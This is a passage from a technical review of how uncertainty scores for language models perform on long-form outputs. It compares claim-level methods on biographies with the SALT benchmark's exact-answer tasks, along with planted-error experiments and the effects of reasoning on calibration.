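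Few researchers have directly measured confidence by position in the output. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, measured accuracy by position on tasks with a single exact answer, such as matrix multiplication. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that accuracy was higher early in an output than late.

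If token probabilities stayed high while accuracy fell, calibration would get worse toward the end. If the average probability stayed at 0.9 while accuracy dropped from 80% to 60%, the calibration error would rise from 0.1 to 0.3. Whether this happens in biographies is an open question. Exact tasks such as matrix multiplication can't settle it, because a model doing them doesn't run out of well-known facts. In one of these tasks, Amit and colleagues found that planted errors lowered later accuracy and that accuracy also fell as the output got longer.

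If miscalibration does grow with position in biographies, Liu and Wu's rescaling method could include position as another group. Their existing groups describe people, but position differs between claims in the same text, so adjusting for it could also change how those claims rank by confidence.

For accurate models, the effect on the ranking would probably be small. Suppose the first sentence of a GPT-4o biography has six claims and the rest has 60, and each part has the precision that Zhao and colleagues measured for it. Ranking the first six claims above the other 60, and treating those 60 as tied, gives a within-response AUROC of only 0.53. Position barely helps to find the false claims because nearly all of them are among the tied 60.

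## Short-answer scores applied to one claim at a time

If uncertainty scores lose accuracy on biographies only because a biography mixes true and false claims, scoring each claim separately should make them as accurate as they are on trivia. Bakman and colleagues tested this with their 19 scores. They had Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini answer 50 biography prompts from FActScore and 50 prompts from LongFact, which covers subjects such as chemistry, gaming and geography. Each model's answers to each set contained between 1,049 and 1,780 claims. GPT-4o mini labelled the claims using Google search results.

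Short-answer scores require both a question and an answer. A claim taken from a biography doesn't come with a question, so the researchers compared three ways of supplying one.

### Finding a question for the claim

The invented Orwell biography contains the false claim that he studied at Oxford. The three procedures would treat it as follows.

| Procedure | Question | Answer that gets the score |
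|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | "Write a short biography of George Orwell" | "George Orwell studied at Oxford" |
| Generated question | "Where did George Orwell study after Eton?" | "George Orwell studied at Oxford" |
| Fresh answer | "Where did George Orwell study after Eton?" | The model's new answer, if it agrees with the claim |

Fresh answers generally gave the highest PRR and the original prompt gave the lowest.

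When a claim is scored as a response to the original prompt, a score based on token probabilities measures how likely the model is to write that claim as its entire biography. After the words "George Orwell", the model might give "was" a probability of 0.9 and "died" a probability of 0.002, because biographies rarely open with a death. The claim "George Orwell died in London" would therefore look very uncertain, even though it is true.

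Semantic entropy has a different problem because it is computed over newly generated biographies and never uses the claim itself. Bakman and colleagues note in an appendix that its value depends only on the prompt. All the claims in a biography therefore get the same score, as if the text had never been split. The score can beat chance only because the researchers ranked claims from different biographies together.

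Generating a question for each claim gives each claim its own score. But suppose the model answers the question about Orwell's studies five times and says each time that he didn't go to university. The semantic entropy is then 0. This calculation, unlike the one Farquhar and colleagues used, doesn't compare the claim with the answers, so it gives the false claim the lowest possible uncertainty.

The fresh-answer procedure adds that comparison. The model answers the question again, and if the new answer doesn't match the claim, the claim gets a very high uncertainty. If the model still says "Oxford", the procedure scores the new answer instead of the claim. The researchers introduced this step so that the scored text would come from the model's own distribution of answers, which should make its token probabilities more meaningful. The mismatch check may matter just as much, since it catches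 errors that some of the scores would miss.

Averaging the scores from five questions per claim almost always worked better than using a single question, and worked better overall than taking the lowest or highest of the five scores. With fresh answers, a mismatch on one of the five questions raises the average without determining the result by itself, but only if the penalty for a mismatch is finite. The published formula uses an infinite penalty.

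### Why a gap remains

Bakman and colleagues found that even with these procedures, PRR was clearly lower than on short questions such as those in TriviaQA, where the best single score had a PRR of 0.78 for Llama and 0.77 for GPT-4o mini.

Those two figures somewhat overstate how well a short-answer score works without training on labelled answers. Two of the 19 scores, LARS and SAPLMA, are small models trained on labelled short answers, including answers to TriviaQA questions. Among the other 17 scores, the best PRR on TriviaQA was 0.68 for Llama and 0.74 for GPT-4o mini. Part of the drop for LARS and SAPLMA may therefore come from moving to an unfamiliar dataset, and that part would also occur with new short questions.

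The researchers didn't test what causes the rest of the gap. Noisy labels from the automated fact-checker probably contribute, and the questions probably do too. In one worked example from the question-writing prompt, the claim is that Abraham Lincoln is best known for leading the country through the Civil War, and the question asks for his most significant historical contribution. A model could reasonably answer that he ended slavery, which would give the claim a high uncertainty even though it isn't wrong.

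Bouchard and colleagues explain why this problem is hard to avoid with small claims, using the example of Katherine Ryan, a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. The claim that she was an actor could lead to the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", which has several correct answers, so disagreement between answers no longer signals an error. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one correct answer but reveals the claim. Asking for all her professions would work, but the full list is in the original sentence, not in the claim.

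Trivia questions are written to have one answer. Splitting a biography into claims makes each claim true or false by itself, but a question about a claim can still have more than one good answer.

Some claims are too subjective to be clearly true or false. From a GPT-4o mini answer about Blizzard Entertainment, the splitting procedure extracted the claim that the company is renowned for its emphasis on quality in gaming. Bouchard and colleagues removed such claims before computing accuracy, while Bakman and colleagues don't describe doing so.

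### The same fact alone and inside a long answer

Trivia questions and biographies also cover different facts, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes that difference by pairing each long question with a set of short questions about the same facts. A long question might ask a model to introduce *The Godfather*, including its director, producer, cast and release date, while the short questions ask for those facts one at a time. The dataset has about 4,000 long questions and more than 20,000 short ones about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, with reference answers from Wikidata.

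The study measures uncertainty that models express in words, such as "I am not sure", rather than scores computed from probabilities or samples. In every prompt, the researchers told the model to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of. They asked each short question five times and counted the fact as known to the model if at least one answer was right. GPT-4o then classified each fact in the model's final answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

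The table gives percentages for six of the ten models. "Accuracy" is the share of facts stated without doubt that were correct.

| | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, long | Known facts correct, alone | Known facts correct, long | Unknown facts flagged, alone | Unknown facts flagged, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 76.9 | 95.1 | 87.2 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.3 | 58.0 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
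| Llama 3 70B | 75.2 | 70.2 | 92.5 | 85.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 72.9 | 66.3 | 92.6 | 83.4 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 47.8 | 48.7 | 85.5 | 79.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 68.9 | 63.2 | 92.2 | 84.7 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

Nine of the ten models were more accurate when they answered one question at a time, usually by 3 to 7 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 11 points, but its published results imply that about 25% of the facts counted as unknown in long answers and 13% in short ones. That share should be the same in both formats, so format alone may not explain the gain.

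All ten models also got fewer known facts right in long answers than in short ones. This comparison favours the short format, because the researchers used the short questions to decide which facts a model knew. Still, Mixtral got 92.6% of its known facts right when asked about them separately and 83.4% in long answers, so at least 9% of those facts were right only in the short format. Asking the question again separately could catch such errors, because the new answer would contradict the long one.

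Changing the format had less effect on expressed doubt, mainly because the models expressed so little. No model flagged more than 6% of its unknown facts in either format. Eight of the ten models flagged a larger share in short answers, though the difference was negligible for Qwen2 7B. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 flagged a smaller share in short answers.

The gap between short and long answers grew when Yang and colleagues used ten worked examples in the prompt to teach the models to express doubt. Llama 3 8B then flagged 86% of unknown facts in short answers but only 12.5% in long ones, and Mistral 7B flagged 58% and 7% respectively. But Llama's short answers became far too cautious and got only 23% of the known facts right.

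Training on examples gave a more balanced result. After training on short answers only, Llama flagged 39% of unknown facts in short answers and 13% in long ones. After training on long answers, it flagged 71% in short answers and 41% in long ones, but the share of known facts it got right in long answers fell from 82% to 58%. Learning to express doubt in short answers therefore carried over only partly to long ones, while training on long answers helped in both formats.

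These results don't show whether perplexity or semantic entropy would also get worse, since a model can give "Oxford" a probability of 0.3 and still write it without a hedge. Running such scores on both halves of the dataset would test this, and Yang and colleagues say the dataset is suitable for such a study.

### Samples that agree on an invented life

Counting how many other samples support a claim does not require a question. It works badly if the samples repeat the same made-up claim, which they can do even when the model's uncertainty about the fact is high. Fan and colleagues give the example of five biographies that Llama 3.3 70B wrote of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. One described him as an Irish architect who founded a firm called Baxter Byrne Associates. All eleven claims in that biography were false, but three of the five biographies supported the claim that he was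 an architect.

When the researchers asked for Byrne's profession in a separate session, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. Both answers are wrong, but the disagreement shows that the model was guessing. In a biography, the guess comes early and the rest of the text has to fit it. Two samples that both start by calling Byrne an architect will therefore also agree on much else, such as his influence on architecture.

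The biographies agree less on details. Six of the eleven claims, including those about the firm and an award, had support from only one of the five biographies, presumably the one they came from. Counting support would already have flagged most of this story, but it was weak on the three general claims, which had a support of 0.6.

The method Fan and colleagues propose, IUQ, combines the two kinds of evidence:

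1. The model writes five long answers and splits them into claims.
2. For each claim, it counts the share of the five answers that support the claim.
3. It writes up to three questions about the claim and answers each one three times in a separate session.
4. It estimates how far these answers contradict the claim and the claims before it.
5. A claim gets a high uncertainty if few samples support it or if the new answers contradict it. Contradictions at earlier claims also count, with an influence that shrinks as the text moves on.

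For Byrne's profession, the model rated the three new answers as 50%, 100% and 100% contradictory. The average is 83%, so the claim's "faithfulness" is 0.17. The answer rated 50% was "He is an architect", which doesn't contradict the claim that Byrne is an Irish architect, so the rating is unreliable.

Checking for contradictions also misses invented claims that could all be true together. When asked what award Byrne had received, the model named medals that differed from the award in the biography. A person can win several awards, so the claim still had a faithfulness score of 0.72. Its low support from other samples was a better sign that it might be false.

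The researchers tested IUQ on 50 people from FActScore and 50 LongFact subjects with Wikipedia articles. The AUROC values in the table are averages over five open models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters.

| Score for each claim | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the claim's tokens in the long answer | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Token entropy of the new short answers | 0.72 | 0.60 |
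| Share of samples that support the claim | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| IUQ | 0.89 | 0.74 |

A score based on token probabilities is more accurate when computed on new short answers than on the long answer, but it is still much less accurate than a simple count of supporting samples. IUQ improves on the count by about 0.03 on biographies and 0.02 on LongFact. On GPT-4o's biographies, IUQ's AUROC was 0.748, no better than the 0.749 of an older score that links claims and samples in a network.

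Most of the gain comes from the contradiction check. In a separate comparison of IUQ's parts, the average across four models on biographies was 0.825 with support alone, 0.849 with the check added, and 0.856 when earlier contradictions also counted.

Fan and colleagues also tried checking the new answers against the claims *after* the one being scored. This lowered the AUROC on biographies for all six models, which they take as evidence that models invent claims to fit what they have already written. But this version also doesn't compare the new answers with the scored claim itself, which may explain some of the drop.

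The Byrne example gives a further reason for doubt, because all eleven claims are false. Raising the uncertainty of every claim in such a biography improves the pooled AUROC, which Fan and colleagues appear to report, but does not help to find an error in a mostly true biography. The gain from IUQ could come largely from recognizing biographies that are false throughout.

### How much claim-level scoring recovers

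Bouchard and colleagues tested newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, on 500 biographies and 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The biographies averaged less than 100 words. The table gives the range across five models for the best version of each kind of score.

| AUROC for single claims | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
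| Support from other samples | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Agreement among new short answers | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |

The best results on biographies are about as high as the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues found for semantic entropy on sentence-length answers. The models and tasks differ, and Bouchard and colleagues didn't test short questions, so this doesn't prove that splitting restores all of the lost accuracy. Bouchard and colleagues' results are also lower for science and geography than for biographies, although the models were about equally accurate on both datasets.

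Fame may explain the difference, because the biographies cover people who range from famous to obscure, while the other dataset contains only subjects with very long Wikipedia articles. If pooled AUROC partly measures how well documented a subject is, it should be lower when all the subjects are well documented. Bakman and colleagues and Fan and colleagues also got better results on biographies than on LongFact, whose subjects tend to be well known. But scientific claims may instead be harder for an entailment model to judge, and none of the three studies reports the within-response rankings that could show which explanation is right.

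Bouchard and colleagues' weak results for new short answers are evidence against their version of the method, but not against asking the model again, which worked best for Bakman and colleagues. Bouchard and colleagues compared the new answers only with each other and not with the claim, so their score can indicate high confidence in a claim that every new answer contradicts. They also asked only one question per claim.

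Splitting an answer into claims also helps when scoring the whole answer. The table gives the correlation between confidence and factual precision, averaged over the five models.

| | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, whole answers | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| BERTScore, whole answers | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Absence of contradiction, whole answers | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Absence of contradiction, averaged over claims | 0.47 | 0.43 |
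| Entailment, averaged over claims | 0.67 | 0.27 |

Semantic entropy is reversed here so that high values mean confidence. The two contradiction rows best isolate the effect of splitting the main answer, because they use the same measure and differ in little else. Splitting raised the correlation by 0.11 on biographies and 0.07 on the other questions. Entailment did much better than contradiction on biographies but worse on science and geography, so the choice of measure can matter more than whether the answer is split.

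A system can also use claim scores to edit an answer. For biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, keeping only the highest-confidence half of the claims raised factual precision, the share of claims that are true, from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, the filter removes about 23 of the 28 false ones, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones.

### Splitting errors and extra model calls

Mistakes by the program that splits the text into claims can make claim-level scores less accurate, although it seems to make few. Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. One claim misstated the original answer, 13 made sense only with the surrounding text, and the program left out three claims. Errors this rare are unlikely to explain much of the remaining gap.

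A list of claims can be faithful to the text and still distort the evaluation. Bakman and colleagues reproduce a biography of the actor Andrew Shue written by Llama 3 8B, along with the 25 claims extracted from it. Two of the claims are that he is a producer and that he has worked as a producer. Three more are that he starred in the film *Mallrats*, that he starred in it alongside Jason Lee, and that he starred in it alongside Jeremy London. If he wasn't in the film, one invention counts as three errors, and detecting it counts as three successes. Two other claims are about his wife's career, so a question about Shue wouldn't test them.

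The larger drawback is computation, especially for methods that generate new questions. For an answer with 25 claims, the question-based method that Bouchard and colleagues tested takes 176 extra model calls, compared with 11 for counting support from ten samples. Verbalized confidence needs only one call per claim, yet it ranked claims better than the question-based method for all five models on science and geography.

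For support counts, most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. Increasing the number of samples from one to three raised the AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, while using more than five typically added less than 0.01.

IUQ uses even more tokens than the network-based score. Fan and colleagues put the increase at 47%, but their baseline includes labelling the claims as correct or incorrect, which a system in use wouldn't do. Without that step, the increase is about 81%, and scoring five answers takes roughly 250,000 tokens, about 190 times as many as writing them.

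## Long outputs with exact answers

When claims are scored one at a time, their labels may be wrong. One program splits the biography into claims, another judges them, and mistakes by either can change the AUROC of the score under test. SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), a benchmark that Amit and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, needs no judge. Each of its tasks has one right answer that is known in advance, so a program can label every part of the output by comparing strings.

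Random label errors pull an AUROC toward 0.5, and non-random errors can distort it more. The researchers calculate that, when the data contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect items, mislabeling the most influential items can shift the AUROC by up to twice the share of wrong labels, or up to 0.20 when 10% of labels are wrong.

### One right answer for every part

Matrix multiplication is the simplest example. Suppose a model has to multiply the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top left number is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the full answer has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). No other answer is correct, and the model can't rephrase this one or leave part of it out.

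If the correct rows are (19, 22) and (43, 50) and a model writes (19, 22) and (43, 52), three of the four numbers are right, one of the two rows is right, and the output as a whole is wrong. Amit and colleagues call the numbers atoms and the rows lines. An atom is the smallest part of an answer that has a meaning of its own, so writing "5" or "−50" instead of 50 gets no partial credit.

The main analysis uses six tasks with 1,748 prompts and 54,797 small units.

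| Task | What the model has to write | Prompts | Small units | Units per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 300 | 863 | 3 |
| Kronecker product | Every number in one matrix times every number in another | 300 | 8,618 | 29 |
| Code | The output of a Python function | 148 | 1,934 | 13 |
| First-order logic | The truth values that follow from given formulas | 400 | 8,410 | 21 |
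| DNA translation | The partner of each letter (A for T, C for G, and the reverse) | 300 | 28,972 | 97 |
| Word collection | All words of one category in a passage, in order | 300 | 6,000 | 20 |

Most of these answers are not very long. A matrix product has about three numbers on average, while the chatbot biographies from 2023 had 26 to 41 claims. Only the DNA answers clearly have more parts than a biography, although each part is tiny.

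The researchers tested more than 50 models (they report 55, but their list has 64 entries). The open models range from 0.5 billion to 358 billion parameters, and the recent ones include GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4.7, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3.6. Memorized answers can't help because the program can generate unlimited new prompts.

On average, 68.0% of the units the models wrote were right in the code task, 39.5% in logic and 37.8% in DNA translation. The DNA figure is surprisingly low for a task that only swaps letters, and part of the reason may be that SALT compares units by position. Suppose each letter is a unit, the right answer has 97 letters, and a model leaves out the 20th but makes no other mistake. The first 19 letters count as right, but SALT compares each later letter with the one before it in the right answer, and only about a quarter of those match by chance. As a result, only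 about 40% of the letters the model wrote count as right.

Amit and colleagues also tried a comparison that allows gaps, which raised precision across the tasks, most clearly in logic. They kept the strict rule for the main results because a right number in the wrong cell of a matrix is still an error. That choice is reasonable, but it means the labels, though free of noise, still depend on a judgment about what counts as an error. After an omission, a model can assign high confidence to letters that are right for the input but in the wrong position. Its confidence score then looks bad for a reason that has little to do with uncertainty.

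### The best confidence scores

The study compares eight scores based on token probabilities with six obtained by asking the model to assess its answer, using versions of P(True) and verbalized confidence. Each pair of scores had more than 500 matched comparisons across models, tasks and prompts. The scores based on token probabilities were significantly better for both ranking and calibration.

The best score for ranking was the sum of a unit's log-probabilities, which gives the same order as its sequence probability. Several scores were almost tied for calibration, with the highest token probability within the unit very slightly ahead in the main text and perplexity listed as best in the appendix. The best scores were mostly the same for small units and lines.

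SALT didn't test scores that compare several samples, although these did best on biographies. Its negative results apply to token probabilities and to the model's own estimates.

Most of the scores need rescaling before their calibration can be measured. The method with the lowest calibration error sorts units into bins by raw score and replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. This worsens the ranking, because two units with raw scores of 0.81 and 0.89 may fall in the same bin and receive the same score.

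The study also measures calibration at different positions in an answer. Without rescaling, the calibration error of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start to above 0.5 near the end, which is consistent with confidence staying high while accuracy fell. With binned rescaling, the error was instead highest at the start.

### Finding the wrong number or the wrong row

When Amit and colleagues ranked the small units within one response, the AUROC for many models was between 0.45 and 0.7. Over much of that range, the ranking would be little better than random guessing for finding the wrong number in a matrix.

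In the pooled ranking, AUROC was significantly higher for lines than for small units. The paper plots these values model by model and doesn't state an average. Its discussion of whole outputs is limited to ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that only some of the models completed. There, lines and whole grids generally ranked better than single cells. (Whole outputs have no within-response ranking, since each response contains only one.)

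For small units, the confidence values of right and wrong answers overlap heavily, so no threshold can separate them well. Amit and colleagues don't claim to fully explain why lines do better. The gap is small in DNA translation and large in word collection.

If errors in SALT come in blocks, lines can have an advantage even though one wrong token becomes harder to detect as the text grows, as the arithmetic of length correction showed. Suppose a wrong unit's log-probability is 0.3 lower on average, while the log-probabilities of all units vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.

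| Comparison | Gap between the averages | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right unit and one wrong unit | 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Ten right units and ten wrong units | 3.0 | 3.16 | 0.75 |
| Ten right units and a line with one wrong unit | 0.3 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

Adding up ten weak signals from a line makes them useful if errors affect the whole line, but gives a worse result if each bad line contains a single error. In SALT, errors tend to follow other errors, partly because one omission can make everything after it wrong.

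Line length may also contribute. A line counts as right only if it matches the answer exactly, so longer lines should be wrong more often. Summed log-probability could therefore rank lines fairly well just by tracking their length, as with long maths solutions. Ranking lines by length alone would show how much of the advantage length explains.

When outputs from different prompts are ranked together, a confidence score also does better if it is lower for hard prompts, just as it does better if it is lower for obscure people. The better results for lines therefore don't establish that a reader could use confidence to find the wrong row in a particular matrix.

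### Errors planted in the earlier text

Across the models, when 15% of the earlier units were wrong, the next unit was right only about half the time. This alone doesn't prove that early errors cause later ones, because a hard prompt would produce both.

To separate the two, Amit and colleagues edited the models' own DNA answers, replacing some correct letters with random wrong ones or some wrong letters with correct ones, and had the model write the next unit again. They kept the prompt the same and used the unedited answer as the baseline for each edited version. The data contain 51,260 cases, including 4,910 baselines.

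Each slope in the table is the estimated change in the probability that the next unit is correct if the share of correct earlier units rises from 0% to 100%. Each estimate controls for the variable in the other row.

| Part of the earlier answer | Slope | Average change after corrections | Average change after planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything before the unit | 0.37 | +0.08 | −0.21 |
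| The last ten units | 0.19 | +0.03 | −0.16 |

The researchers conclude that the whole earlier answer matters about twice as much as the last ten letters. This is true of their total shares, but each recent letter matters more than each distant one. With 50 letters already written, a distant letter accounts for about 0.37 ÷ 50 = 0.007. Each of the last ten accounts for that plus 0.19 ÷ 10 = 0.019, so it matters between three and four times as much. The whole answer has the larger total effect because it contains more letters.

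The probability that the next unit was correct fell by 0.50 as the answer grew, and by 0.43 when the correctness of the earlier text was held constant. Earlier errors therefore accounted for only a small part of the apparent length effect. About 95% of the fall came within the first 67 units.

Amit and colleagues therefore describe length as a limited burden and earlier errors as the main driver, but their own results make this doubtful. A fall of 0.43 is larger than the 0.37 difference that the slope predicts between an entirely wrong earlier answer and an entirely right one. Their fitted curve also predicts that, even with no earlier errors, the probability of a correct answer drops from 0.92 at the start to 0.23 in the longest answers, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four letters. The curve may flatten simply because accuracy has already fallen to chance level. Length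 also wasn't randomized, and the researchers call this result an association.

### Why a false first sentence did so little harm

For biographies, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that a false first sentence barely changed the accuracy of what followed, and a longer preceding text made almost no difference.

The second sentence lost only 0.5 points of precision, and the small amount of planted error is probably not the whole reason. The edit lowered the first sentence's precision by 14 points, so at the DNA slope of 0.37 the second sentence would have lost about 5 points, although that slope is only a rough guide to biographies.

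The obvious explanation is that later parts of an answer depend on earlier ones in SALT and not in a biography. Amit and colleagues define this kind of dependence precisely. A unit depends on earlier ones if its correct value can't be worked out from the input without them:

correct unit = f(relevant parts of the input, earlier correct units)

In first-order logic, one truth value may be needed to derive the next. In DNA translation, each answer is independent of the earlier ones, because A always pairs with T. The researchers chose DNA for the experiment because they could change earlier letters without changing the right answer for later ones. Most biography claims are also independent by this definition, since, for example, the year Orwell died doesn't follow from the year he was born.

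So logical dependence can't explain the difference. The difference may arise because the model needs its earlier output to continue a DNA sequence. To write the 60th letter, it has to find the 60th letter of the input, and the 59 letters already written are its only record of where it is. Wrong letters make that record less reliable, and a longer record is harder to use. A biography doesn't require the model to keep track of its position, because the name in the prompt and the facts from training are enough to write the next claim.

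*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) offers some support. It had models keep a written counter while carrying out simple steps, and inserted blocks of extra text into the context. The extra text reduced accuracy on the counter far more than on the steps.

This account would also explain why corrections help so little. If a model skips a letter, the rest of its answer still matches the input, but shifted by one place. Correcting half of the later letters produces a text that doesn't fully match the input with or without the shift.

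Models may also imitate their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models err more when their own past errors are in the context. Gemma 3 12B performed considerably better when limited to the most recent turns, though this works only for tasks that don't need the older turns. An answer full of wrong letters could similarly act as a set of bad examples. Having the model number each letter would help to show whether it is losing its place or imitating its errors, because numbering would keep its place but leave the wrong letters in the context.

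Some biography claims depend on earlier text, such as those that elaborate on an invented job. The DNA experiment is probably the better guide for these claims, though for a different reason.

### Reasoning improves accuracy and worsens ranking

SALT also compares models that answer directly with versions of the same architecture and size that were trained to reason first. According to the main text, reasoning raised precision by 78.2% and reduced calibration error by 60.8%, but lowered AUROC by 23.3%. These are relative changes, so a 23.3% fall from an AUROC of 0.70, for example, would leave 0.54.

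The appendix gives much smaller effects on confidence.

| Median change from direct answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning | | about −2% |
| Model trained to reason | about −16% | about −5% |
| Both | about −21% | about −11.6% |

The paper doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures. Both show a loss of ranking ability, but it is unclear whether the loss is slight or severe. A 5% fall from 0.70 would leave 0.67.

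The better calibration seems to come from higher accuracy, since reasoning had no significant effect of its own after controlling for precision. But among the 16 models with a precision of at least 60%, the more accurate ones had higher calibration errors.

The ranking is probably worse because SALT scores only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Suppose a model works out the last number of the matrix as 52 instead of 50, giving the wrong digit a probability of 0.4. When it copies 52 into the final answer, the probability may be 0.99, the same as for the correct numbers. The score includes only the second probability, so it doesn't reflect the model's earlier uncertainty.

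*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found the same trade-off in models that answer questions about images. Switching Qwen3-VL-8B from its ordinary version to its reasoning version lowered the PRR of mean token entropy from 0.735 to 0.086 on pictures of pets and from 0.413 to −0.056 on visual maths problems. In a separate comparison, prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised confidence scores based on token probabilities for both right and wrong answers. It did not inflate agreement between samples, which ranked answers better with reasoning than without.

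That fits the copying explanation, because a new sample works through the reasoning again and can reach a different number. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that average AUROC rose with more samples, both for stated confidence and for agreement. Reasoning therefore seems to make only one kind of confidence score less reliable.

It is less clear whether reasoning protects a model from its earlier errors. In SALT, reasoning models were as likely as non-reasoning models to make errors after earlier mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* cites experiments in which thinking before each step removed the harm from past errors. The SALT comparison used no planted errors, so hard prompts could explain its result.

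### What carries over to prose

SALT's answers have no paraphrases, obscure people or optional facts, but token probabilities were still poor at showing which small units within a response were wrong. Noisy fact-checking, differences in wording and rare subjects are all absent from SALT, so they can't be the only reasons these scores do badly on single claims.

The same simplicity prevents SALT from testing the other causes, such as two true biographies mentioning different facts, or a model running out of facts it knows well. A matrix has a fixed number of entries, and the last is no more obscure than the first. A biography claim is also more complex than a letter or a number, so the AUROC for small units isn't an estimate of the AUROC for claims.

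Amit and colleagues checked whether the scores that work best on SALT also work best elsewhere. For lines, the rank correlation between the scores' performance on SALT and on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, was 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for calibration error. The agreement depended on how they rescaled the scores, and was weak on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Neither test contains prose, and a biography draws on knowledge more than on calculation. On this evidence, doing best on SALT isn't a good enough reason for a developer to choose a score for biographies.

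The paired short and long questions from Yang and colleagues and from *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* are closer to prose and still have reference answers. Each long prompt in *The Curious Case* contains five factual questions, so researchers could plant a wrong answer to the first and measure the accuracy and confidence of the other four answers. If the harm in SALT comes from the model losing its place in a sequence, a wrong answer to an unrelated question should do little harm.
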